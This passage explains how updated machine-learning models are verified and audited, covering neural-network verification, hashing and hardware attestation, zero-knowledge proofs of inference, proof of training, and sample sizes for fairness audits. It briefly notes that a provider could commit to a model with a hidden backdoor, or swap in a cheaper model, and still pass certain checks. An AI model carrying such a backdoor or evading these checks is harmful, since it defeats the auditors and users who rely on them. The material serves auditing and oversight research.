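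Simple ranges are often too loose. Suppose that a different update leaves the weight on h₁ at 1 but changes the sign of the weight on h₂, so that y = h₁ + h₂. Adding the two ranges gives a bound of 2. But the units can't both reach 1, because h₁ does so only at (1, 0) and h₂ only at (1, 1). To keep track of this, verifiers bound each unit by a straight line in the inputs. When the input z to a ReLU runs from −1 to 1, its output never rises above (z + 1)/2, so:

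h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound falls to 1.5, which is still above 1.2. The verifier now splits the problem according to whether a unit is on (its input is positive) or off, and bounds each case separately:

| Case | Output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| h₂ off | h₁ | 1 |
| h₂ on, h₁ off | h₂ | 1 |
| Both on | (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

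Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1. Bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch-and-bound. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines it with straight-line bounds computed on graphics processors, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

For a ReLU network, splitting always gives an answer eventually, because the network is a linear formula once every unit is fixed as on or off. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the exact problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Such an algorithm would also quickly solve many other problems that are thought to be hard.

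This is because ReLU units can compute logical operations. If x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1, then h₂ in the example equals 1 exactly when both are 1, and h₁ equals 1 exactly when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. A network built from units like these can represent any logical formula, with a few extra units to rule out fractional inputs. Deciding whether the output can reach 1 then amounts to deciding whether any inputs make the formula true, which is the classic NP-complete problem. This is the worst case. In practice, many units stay on or stay off throughout the region, so the verifier never has to split them.

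### Reusing an old proof

Verifiers normally start from scratch after even a slight update to a network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that saves how the old proof split the problem into cases and starts the new proof from the final set of cases.

In the last example, the original proof needed five bounds: one for the whole problem, one each for h₂ on and h₂ off, and two more for the split on h₁. Suppose an update raises the weight on h₁ to 1.1. Starting from the three stored cases, the verifier calculates new upper bounds of 1.1, 1 and 1.1. All are below 1.2, so three calculations are enough instead of five. Because the verifier recomputes every bound with the new weights, a bad set of stored splits can slow it down but can't produce a false proof. IVAN also discards splits that helped little the first time. In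 the paper's own small example, this reduces the number of bounds from nine to three.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. On ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it was on average 3.8 times as fast, and its best single result was 43 times as fast. Ugare and colleagues intended IVAN for updates that change the weights slightly, such as storing them with fewer digits. The stored splits refer to particular units, so the new network must have the same architecture. After retraining from a different random seed, a given unit may compute something entirely different, and the old splits would probably help little.

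Speed-ups of this size help a developer who can already verify a network, but they hardly help with verifying larger networks. In the worst case, each additional unit that needs splitting doubles the work, so a verifier that is 2.4 times as fast can handle about one more such unit in the same time.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of on and off units it has found to be impossible, then skips them when it checks related properties of the same network. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. Changing the network's weights can make an impossible combination possible, so the verifier could not simply reuse its list after an update.

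### Which networks and properties the tools can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, gives the best public picture of their reach. The 2025 competition had 25 sets of problems, on networks with between 100 and 138 million weights. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for running out of time, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues describe the problems, which included the following:

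| Network | Weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers with a small version of the design used in language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the label |
| Predictors of how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays steady, moves in the right direction, or stays within a given range |
| Planners for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The plan breaks physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
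| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The vehicle in the image appears at about the requested distance |
| A large image classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | Changing from one to all 150,528 pixel values slightly does not change the label |

The organizers set the problems in the table, and the tools did not solve all of them. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The road-image generators have up to 68 million weights, but only five input numbers vary. The classifiers in the first row are much smaller, and their designers kept them shallow because their architecture is hard to verify. They classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. A seventh competition was due in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the tools may have improved since.

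Most of these properties concern small changes around a particular input. A proof that one photograph keeps its label after slight changes does not cover the next photograph. Some proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, although computers round them. PyRAT, the tool that came third, accounts for rounding, which matters when an operator moves a network to different hardware.

None of the 25 problem sets concerned fairness. Ugare and colleagues mention fairness as a property that a verifier can check, which is true in one narrow sense. If a lender's network receives a table of facts about each applicant, a verifier can run two copies side by side and prove that changing only the entry for race never changes the decision. But a network could pass this test while using postcode as a stand-in for race, or by refusing everyone. The test can't be applied to face recognition, because a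 photograph has no separate entry for race.

Group gaps are harder still to state as formal properties, because they depend on how common different inputs are. Suppose that a face-search program wrongly matches 1% of sharp photographs and 10% of blurred ones, whichever group the person belongs to. If 10% of group A's photographs are blurred and 40% of group B's are, the false-match rates are:

Group A: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

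Group B: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

The gap of 2.7 points comes from the photographs, and new cameras could close it without any change to the weights. A verifier with access only to the network can't calculate the gap. It also can't tell which matches are false, since that depends on who is in each photograph. Someone has to collect a sample of cases to supply the frequencies and the true identities.

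### Checking which model is running

A proof or test result is useful only if people can tell whether it applies to a given model. The simplest tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A developer who publishes the hash of a model's weights is committed to those weights, and an auditor with a copy of the file can recompute the hash and compare.

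A hash detects every change to the file but doesn't show how much the change matters. Rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole model. A hash of the weights alone also misses changes made elsewhere in the system, such as when the police lower the threshold on a face-search system or enlarge its database. To cover the whole configuration, the commitment has to include the threshold and the database as well.

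Developers can also commit to a model in pieces. They divide the weights into blocks, hash each block, then hash the hashes in pairs until one hash is left. To show that a block belongs to the committed model, they supply the block and one hash for each level of pairing, or 20 hashes for a million blocks. Most of the cryptographic proofs described below use this structure, called a Merkle tree.

A published hash does not stop a provider from running a different model. Hardware attestation is meant to address this with a secret signing key that the manufacturer builds into a chip. When the machine loads its software, the chip hashes what was loaded and signs the result. A customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and the hash against the approved version. The hash must cover the weights and settings as well as the program. Otherwise, an operator can load different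 weights into an approved program and still get a valid signature.

Attestation adds little computation, since the model runs in the ordinary way. Its weakness, according to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, is that it moves the customer's trust to the chip maker. The customer must believe that the maker has protected its master keys, that the chip's built-in software has no exploitable flaws, and that nobody can extract secrets by watching the chip's timing or power use. The last assumption is harder to rely on when the party being audited owns the machine. Attestation also works only on chips that support it.

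An auditor who has a copy of the model does not need special hardware. *TOPLOC* has the provider save a compact record of the model's internal signals as the model generates text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the record. In the researchers' tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Song objects that a customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden instructions needed to repeat the calculation. A regulator could demand both, but it would then need the computers to run the model.

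### Proving where an answer came from

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that the committed model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The underlying trick is that checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, is C. If each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, recomputing C in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker instead picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether:

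A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes three million multiplications. If the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime p, the test misses an error in C with a probability of at most 1/p. With a prime near two billion, one random list is almost always enough. Proofs for neural networks extend the idea to every step of the calculation and let the checker use a commitment to the weights instead of the weights.

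These proofs need exact arithmetic, which ordinary language models don't have. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) explains that rounding makes a model's results depend on the software, the order of additions and how many requests the computer handles at once. Sable therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic in which every rounding step has a single correct result. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, it proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the converted model.

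The conversion is itself an update. On a standard text, the converted model's top choice of next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. Solberg also converted a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and gave both versions 1,319 school mathematics problems. The original began 92 answers in a step-by-step style, and the converted version began 527 that way. The converted version scored only 1.7 points lower, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown little of the change. An auditor who tested the original model would have to repeat the tests on the converted one, because that is the model the proof identifies.

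Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 would reveal the whole model, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for models whose weights are private. It is meant to catch a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the answer on its way to the user.

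Solberg describes a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 401 billion weights for any one token. The proofs hide the weights, and each request needs about 18.8 megabytes. Anthropic's team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but only tested the programs that carry it out. By default, each proof covers a single token of the reply. An optional setting covers every token but applies a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choices that most chatbots make among likely words. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text. Pogorelec (2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

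A provider could reduce the computation needed by proving only some answers. If each proof took 50 times as much computation as running the model, and a regulator demanded proofs for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random, the proofs would add about 5% to the provider's computation. The provider would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the regulator had picked. Otherwise, it could use the right model only for those.

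Others economize inside the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Its own method records the whole run but opens only a path of neurons through it, which takes milliseconds. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random blocks of the calculation and leaves the model in its ordinary arithmetic, so the provider does not have to serve a converted version. If a share s of the blocks is wrong, the chance that k independent checks all miss them is:

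(1 − s)ᵏ

A dishonest provider could keep generating proofs until the checks happened to miss the errors, and Song allows for about 18 billion billion attempts. To keep the risk below one in a trillion across that many attempts, the system needs 105 checks of each kind if half the work is wrong, and 691 if a tenth of it is. By default, it guarantees detection only when at least half the work is wrong. This would catch a provider who answers entirely with a cheaper model, but could miss one who falsifies a smaller share of the work. Song's full demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds.

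All these methods establish which model ran, but none shows that the model behaves well. A provider could commit to a model with a hidden backdoor and then give a valid proof for every harmful answer. A police supplier could prove that the approved version of its facial recognition software returned a particular match, even if the match was wrong. The proof is useful because it connects an answer to whatever an auditor has separately found out about the model version that produced it.

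### Proving the result of an audit

A developer can use the same cryptography to prove a model's test score. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for an auditor who is not allowed to see the weights. The auditor first chooses a measure and the range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test questions only after that, because a developer who saw them earlier could train the model to answer them. Finally, the developer runs the committed model on the questions and proves the score.

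The measure can be a group gap. If L is the model's average error on a set of examples, and S₀ and S₁ are examples from two groups, the developer proves the value of:

gap = L(S₀) − L(S₁)

This avoids the difficulty of stating fairness for all inputs by returning to a sample. The proof guarantees that the developer calculated the gap correctly for the committed model on those examples. The auditor is responsible for whether the examples resemble the people the system will be used on. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or fitness for use.

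For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving one test of 512 tokens takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds, after two to three and a half minutes to commit to the weights. The estimate is the sum of separate timings of the model's components on artificial data, so a complete audit might take longer. At 50 seconds per example, 1,000 examples would take about 14 hours unless the developer could prove them in batches.

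An update requires a new commitment and a new proof. It should also require new questions, because the developer has seen the first set and could have included it in the retraining. Passing the same questions again would therefore be weak evidence.

### Proving how a model was trained

The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", but the system leaves out the training process because proving it takes so much computing power. Liang and colleagues collected the computing requirements of earlier systems that do include it. The table compares these with the requirements for proving outputs and test scores. The researchers used different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful.

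| System | What it proves | Weights | Work covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training | 1,000 | A training run | 600 s |
| ZKAudit | Training | 3.5 million | One training step | 328 s |
| Kaizen | Training | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Test score | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 512 tokens | 41 to 59 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Test score | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 s |
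| zkLLM | Output | 7 billion | One run | 388 s |
| Sable | Output | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Output | 401 billion | 24 sets of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s |

Proving 10,000 training steps for a network of only 10 million weights would take 102 days at Kaizen's rate. A training step takes more computation than running the model because, after the forward pass through the network, it requires a backward pass to work out the adjustments and then a change to every weight. For large models, researchers have therefore looked for evidence that takes less computation to produce than a full cryptographic proof.

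One approach is proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues formalized in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the data used between them, and a verifier reruns some of the intervals to see whether each one produces the next checkpoint. This was meant to show that the developer had done the computing needed to train the model. Some early schemes turned out to be forgeable, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists robustness against forgery as unsolved.

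Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, study how to verify which data produced a model's weights. They have the developer commit to the random seed in advance, which limits the freedom to invent a training history afterwards. They also test for recently seen examples, on which a model does unusually well for a while. If the developer claims that certain examples came just before a checkpoint, the verifier can look for this temporary improvement. The tests caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time. New attacks may evade them, and unlike a cryptographic proof, the method has no calculated limit on a cheat's chance of success.

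Frequent updates make training records harder to verify. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers commit to a transcript of the training run before they know how the verifier will check it. It notes that this approach is hard to extend to systems that learn from their own activity, because nobody knows the training data in advance. Cursor's constantly retrained coding assistant is one such system.

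Even knowing all the training data would not reveal how an updated model behaves, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. A training record is more useful for questions about the data, such as whether a supplier used photographs it had no right to keep. But under the 2023 proposal, a transcript counts as false only if it differs from the true one by more than a set amount, so a developer could leave out a few examples and still pass. Even a few can matter, as they did in Rao and colleagues' experiment with financial advice.

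## How many test cases an audit needs, and which later updates it can cover

An auditor who has neither a model's weights nor a record of its training can still submit cases to the model and count the results. In this black-box audit, as in an opinion poll, the auditor measures a rate in a sample and infers that the rate among all cases is close to it. A formula gives the number of cases needed for a chosen accuracy, but the result applies only to the model tested. For the result to still hold after an update, the auditor must also limit what the owner may change.

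### Sample sizes for a rate and a gap

Suppose the auditor draws n cases independently from the population on which the owner uses the system, and the model gives a positive decision in a share p̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that p̂ differs from the true rate p by e or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 × exp(−2ne²)

To keep this chance at or below d, the auditor needs 2 × exp(−2ne²) ≤ d. Dividing by 2, taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

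n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For a margin of two percentage points (e = 0.02) and 95% confidence (d = 0.05), the formula gives 3.689/0.0008, or about 4,600 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 18,400, while keeping the two-point margin and raising the confidence to 99% takes about 6,600. The formula is cautious because it holds for any true rate. The usual polling formula, an approximation, gives at most 2,400 cases for a two-point margin at 95% confidence. Neither formula depends on the size of the model, so larger models don't need more cases.

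A group gap needs more cases because both groups contribute sampling error. With m cases from each group, the requirement becomes:

m ≥ ln(2/d) / e²

For the same margin and confidence, that is 9,200 cases per group, or 18,400 in all. With only 1,000 cases from the smaller group, this method can't guarantee a margin below 4.3 points, however many cases the auditor draws from the larger one.

Measuring several rates at once also takes more cases, since each rate adds another chance of a misleading sample. An auditor who measures K rates can replace d with d/K. For 20 rates, this raises the requirement from 4,600 cases to 8,400.

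### Errors too rare for a two-point margin

A margin of two percentage points is too wide to be useful for a system that scans crowds. The National Physical Laboratory estimated 1 false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000 faces, a rate of less than 0.02%. By Hoeffding's formula, an audit would need about 60 million cases to get a margin as small as that rate.

The auditor needs far fewer to show only that the rate is below a limit. If the true rate is q, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives:

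n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

For q = 1/5,700, the auditor needs about 17,100 trials without an error. If the true error rate were 1 in 5,700 or higher, an error-free run of that length would occur at most 5% of the time. One false alert would raise the requirement to about 27,000 trials.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate were 1 in 11,400, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 17,100 trials without an error. Measuring an error rate of 1 in 5,700 to within a fifth of its value would take about 550,000 trials.

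The trials also have to be independent. If 1,000 volunteers each walk past a camera 17 times, the auditor has 17,000 trials but much less information than 17,000 different people would provide. Software that wrongly matches a volunteer to someone on the watchlist will probably do so again on that volunteer's next pass.

### Holding the owner to its answers

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider an owner who passes an audit and then switches to a more profitable model. They assume that the new model must give the same answers as the old one on the audited cases, since the auditor could ask about those cases again. Its answers on all remaining cases can change.

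Auditing a random sample leaves the owner a lot of freedom to change the model later. Suppose a lender approves half of the 800 applicants in group A, and an auditor checks 400 of them at random, finding 200 approvals. The lender must keep those 400 decisions, but it can later approve or reject all of the other 400 applicants. Group A's approval rate could end up anywhere from 25% to 75%, even though the audit was accurate at the time.

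To prevent this, Yan and Zhang have the auditor use knowledge of the owner's model class, the set of models from which the owner chooses. Let μ(h) be the gap in positive decisions under model h, and let μ̂ be the auditor's estimate. An audit is manipulation-proof to within e if:

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ e for every h in the class that gives the audited answers

Knowing the model's class can greatly reduce the number of questions an auditor needs to ask. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income, and the auditor has a list of applicants' incomes, with half the applicants in each of two groups. The auditor first asks about the applicant with the median income. If the lender approves that person, the cutoff must be lower, so the auditor next asks about the middle of the lower half. After seven questions, only 1/128 of the applicants remain in doubt, and they make up at most 1.6% of either group.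 Any cutoff consistent with the answers therefore gives the same gap between the groups' approval rates to within 1.6 points. Seven questions are enough instead of thousands, and the result also covers any later cutoff that gives the same answers.

For more complicated classes, Yan and Zhang define an optimal strategy, but even approximating the number of questions it needs is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. Their practical method starts by guessing a model. It finds a set of cases such that every model agreeing with the guess on all of them has nearly the same gap, then asks the owner for the model's answers on those cases. If the answers match the guess, the audit is finished. Otherwise, the method revises the guess and tries again.

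The experiments used simple models trained on two datasets, one of criminal defendants (COMPAS) and one of school students. With budgets of 20 to 120 questions, the method always left the model's owner less room to change the gap than random sampling did. No single method was consistently best at estimating the current gap.

A manipulation-proof audit can also need far more test cases than an ordinary one. Suppose every model in a class rejects all of group B, but the class includes a model for every possible combination of acceptances and rejections among the million members of group A. An ordinary audit can estimate the gap between the groups' acceptance rates to within 25 percentage points, with 90% confidence, from 24 random members of group A. A manipulation-proof audit needs at least 500,000 to make the same estimate.

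The seven-question audit also prevents the lender from changing its model much afterwards, because moving the cutoff past even 1% of applicants would change an audited answer. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) make this objection more generally. They argue that Yan and Zhang's method needs about as many questions as reconstructing the model, so an owner who must keep all the answers is left with essentially the same model.

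The objection is weaker when models can treat individuals differently and still have the same gap. If every model in a class approves exactly half of each group, the auditor knows without any queries that the gap is zero, and the owner can switch among them freely. Yan and Zhang's optimal strategy stops as soon as the remaining models agree closely enough on the gap, even if they disagree about individuals. But their rule prevents an owner from correcting a mistake in an audited case, even when the correction would leave the gap within the margin.

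### Models that can fit any answers

For very flexible models, keeping the audited answers hardly restricts the owner at all. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a class that contains every possible assignment of decisions to people. Let u_A and u_B be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has not checked. To favour group A as much as possible, the owner approves everyone unchecked in A and rejects everyone unchecked in B. To favour group B, it does the reverse. The distance between the two resulting gaps is:

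range = u_A + u_B

If the auditor has checked 10% of each group, the range is 1.8 out of a possible 2 (from −1 to +1). Only the number of people checked in each group matters, so a carefully chosen sample does no better than a random one. The same is true when the auditor doesn't know the owner's model class and has to allow for every possibility.

Real models can't produce every possible assignment of answers to cases, but large ones can fit any answers on a limited set of cases while being optimized for a different goal on the rest. Godinot and colleagues argue that random sampling is the best strategy for these models too. But their proof only sets a lower bound on the owner's remaining freedom, so well-chosen questions might do somewhat better than random ones.

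Another example is a toy model that memorizes decisions for some people and rejects everyone else. When the population was 1,000 and the model could memorize 500 decisions, even the best choice of 300 questions barely reduced the range to 1.

Godinot and colleagues trained four kinds of model on three datasets, trying 500 combinations of settings and auditing 10% of each dataset. The more easily a class could fit random answers, the more its owner could change the gap after the audit. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best allowed little manipulation, so an honest company would probably have chosen a model that is easy to audit. But choosing the most manipulable settings usually lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset, which covered 395 students.

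An auditor can still measure the current gap to within two points using 18,400 random cases, however flexible the model is. But the auditor can't constrain the owner's next model with black-box questions alone. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access or require the owner to supply fairness certificates that are easy to check.

### Approving a set of updates in advance

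Ajarra and Basu give the owner more freedom by letting it change audited answers, provided the gap stays the same. The owner supplies a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions and declares the class of models from which it will choose its update. The current model does not have to belong to that class, and the auditor does not have to know how the current model works. From this information, the auditor estimates the current gap and looks for the "prospect class", the updates that keep the gap within a chosen tolerance of its current value.

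Suppose a lender proposes four updates and the tolerance is two points:

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Size of gap | In the prospect class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 40% | 10 points | |
| Update 1 | 55% | 46% | 9 points | Yes |
| Update 2 | 52% | 37% | 15 points | No |
| Update 3 | 30% | 19% | 11 points | Yes |
| Update 4 | 40% | 50% | 10 points | Yes |

A class is weakly auditable if, for any population and any chosen accuracy and confidence, an auditor can use a limited sample to find one model whose gap is as close as possible to the current model's. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find all the models that preserve the gap and exclude all the others. In the table, a weak audit would return Update 4, and a strong audit would return Updates 1, 3 and 4.

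The table also shows two changes that the definition misses. Update 4 reverses which group the lender favours, and Update 3 makes the lender reject many more people in both groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), a follow-up by Ajarra and Basu, handles the reversal by tracking the direction of the gap.

Another problem is that they measure the tolerance from the closest model in the declared class. If the lender had proposed only Update 2, that update would count as the closest, and the prospect class would contain it despite its 15-point gap. A regulator would therefore need to add a fixed limit on the gap, also because an update shouldn't pass just for preserving a large gap.

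The Empirical Property Optimization algorithm first measures the current gap in the sample. It then calculates each candidate model's gap on the same people and returns the candidate whose gap is closest to the current one. If the class has too many models to try one by one, ordinary training software can search for the closest match.

This requires a sample that is accurate for every candidate at once, but the extra cost is modest. Treating K candidates like K separate measurements gives:

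m ≥ ln(2K/d) / e²

With a two-point margin and 95% confidence, an audit needs 9,200 test cases per group to cover one model, 26,500 to cover 1,000 models, and 43,800 to cover a million. The owner can choose among the models after seeing the results, as long as it declared the list before the auditor drew the sample. In Ajarra and Basu's theorem that every finite class is weakly auditable, the number of cases depends on the number of models and the margin in the same way, but with larger constants.

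They also suggest that an owner could combine the approved models by majority vote, but this can break the guarantee. Suppose three models each approve one of three applicants from group A and one of three from group B, so each model's gap is zero. If all three choose the same person from A but each chooses a different person from B, the majority vote approves one person from A and nobody from B, a gap of 33 percentage points.

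### Classes with infinitely many models

A model with even one continuously adjustable weight belongs to an infinite class, so K can't be used. Learning theory instead uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a class can assign every combination of yes and no. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't divide any set of four points in all sixteen.

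Ajarra and Basu's SP dimension (for "statistical parity") tries to leave out combinations that treat the groups alike. For s₀ points from one group and s₁ from the other, it counts:

2^(s₀ + s₁) + s₀ + s₁ − 2^s₀ − 2^s₁

The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such count over sets of points that the class can label in every possible way. In the paper's example, two points from one group and one from the other give a count of 8 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 5, so lines in a plane have an SP dimension of about 2.3. The eight ways to label these points also produce five different gaps, but the two numbers can differ. Two points from each group give a count of 12 but still only five possible gaps.

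When the points include both groups, the formula removes at most half the combinations, so the resulting dimension is at most 1 below the VC dimension. For a large neural network, this barely changes the number of test cases an audit needs.

The paper's main theorem is that a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite. The number of cases sufficient for an audit grows with the SP dimension and, apart from a logarithm, with 1/e². It also grows as the sample becomes less balanced, with a 95-to-5 split between the groups needing about five times as many cases as an even one. For an SP dimension of 10, an even split and a five-point margin, the formula gives 10.7 million cases, so it is more useful for showing how the number grows than for planning an audit.

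The lower bound is less certain. The theorem gives a minimum number of test cases that grows with 1/e², but the proof in the appendix supports only 1/e, which is 50 times smaller when e is 0.02. The conference version, *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (2026), still uses the SP dimension to measure difficulty.

Ajarra and Basu state that a class with infinite VC dimension is neither weakly nor strongly auditable. Practical networks have a finite number of weights and, as they note, a finite VC dimension, so this result doesn't rule out auditing them. However, an audit may need an impractically large sample.

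Strong auditing is even harder, because an infinite class can contain infinitely many updates with the right gap. Ajarra and Basu show that every finite class is strongly auditable. For infinite classes, they instead estimate the prospect ratio, the share of the class that preserves the gap. The auditor draws models at random from the class and counts how many preserve it. A theorem bounds the error from sampling both people and models, but the estimate depends on how the auditor draws the models, which Ajarra and Basu call a largely arbitrary choice. An owner also can't use the ratio to determine whether a particular update preserves the gap.

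Their experiments used the same two datasets as Yan and Zhang's. The current model was a logistic regression, and the owner planned to replace it with either a small neural network or a random forest (a collection of decision trees). The auditor drew a limited number of models of the new kind. In two experiments, only 7.5% and 12.5% of them preserved the gap, so an owner who ignored the gap would probably have changed it.

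With 1,000 cases, the estimated share of qualifying models was off by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points on the defendant data and by almost nothing on the student data. The estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the defendant data and 0.8 points on the student data. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the error stayed below its 0.5-point tolerance.

Guaranteeing a tolerance that small for a wider population would take about 147,600 cases per group, but the defendant dataset has only 6,172 records. The version of the student dataset that Godinot and colleagues used has fewer than 1,000 records, so the near-perfect result there may only mean that the sample included almost all of them.

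### Disclosure and a stable population

These results rest on different assumptions about what the owner reveals, and all of them assume that the population stays the same:

| Approach | What the owner must provide | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Honest answers from the model in use | The current rate or gap |
| Yan and Zhang | Its model class, and the same answers to audited cases in future | Later models in that class that keep those answers |
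| Ajarra and Basu | An honest random sample of decisions, and the class of intended updates | Updates in that class that the auditor finds to preserve the gap |
| Godinot and colleagues | The same answers to audited cases in future, from a very flexible or undisclosed class | Very little about later models |

An auditor would do better to draw the test cases independently, because an owner who supplies them could leave out unfavourable ones. Ajarra and Basu's follow-up also considers an owner who falsifies answers to hide a gap between groups. The auditor submits one person from each group, and the owner reveals only the difference between the two decisions, which makes the model harder to copy. The average of these differences equals the gap. A robust version tolerates some false responses, provided the chance of falsification stays below one half. An owner who recognized the audit and falsified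 every response would exceed that limit.

Deployed systems often don't meet the disclosure requirement. Godinot and colleagues note that online systems change constantly and that most of these changes aren't recorded. Cursor, for example, frequently retrains its coding assistant. A declared class broad enough to cover that retraining would include every setting of the weights, and approving it in advance would require an enormous sample. Measuring each release separately would take fewer test cases, but the auditor would have to repeat the measurement for every release.

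Police face search is a more promising case if only the threshold may change. An auditor who records similarity scores for a sample of searches can recalculate the results at every threshold. About 4,600 cases are enough to estimate a single rate to within two percentage points at all thresholds at once, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The police could then change the threshold without invalidating the measurement, although measuring rare false matches would still require a much larger sample. Adding faces to the database or replacing the software would change the scores, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

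The audit's result would also stop holding if different people began to appear in the searches. Restricting updates cannot prevent this, as Instacart's experience in the pandemic showed. If 5% of the cases in each group are replaced by cases of a new kind, each group's rate can change by up to five percentage points, so the gap between groups can move by as much as 10 points even if the model is never updated. That is five times the margin the auditor obtained from 18,400 cases.

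## Measuring whether an update widened or narrowed the gap between groups

The gap between groups can change because the owner updated the model or because the people in the data changed. Comparing the gap before and after an update can't separate these causes. Suppose last year a model found 90% of the real positives in group A and 80% in group B, a gap of 10 points. After an update, this year's figures are 88% and 82%, and the owner reports that the update narrowed the gap to 6 points. An auditor then runs last year's model on this year's cases, and it finds 86% and 84%. Without the update the gap would have been 2 points, so the update widened it by 4 points.

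### Scoring the same cases with both models

In a paired audit, the auditor keeps the original model frozen. In each period the auditor collects fresh labelled cases (cases whose correct answers are known) and scores every one with both the frozen and the updated model. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied how far such audits can be trusted. Their measure is the average difference in the size of the gap:

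D = (1/T) × Σ (|uₜ| − |fₜ|)

Here T is the number of periods, uₜ is the updated model's gap in period t, and fₜ is the frozen model's gap on the same cases, both in percentage points. A negative D means the gap was smaller on average with updating. The auditor calculates D separately for true-positive and false-positive rates.

Because D is an average, it can hide a trend. For example, D is zero if updating narrows the gap by 4 points in each of the first five periods and widens it by 4 in each of the next five, even though the latest model is the worse one.

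Using the same cases for both models also usually makes the comparison more precise. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy cases from group A, both models do well on them, and much of the effect cancels when the gaps are compared. This works only when both models favour the same group. When they favour opposite groups, the easy cases enlarge one gap and shrink the other. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations, overlap between the two models' predictions cut the variance of the estimate by about half when the models favoured the same group and raised it by about half when they favoured opposite groups.

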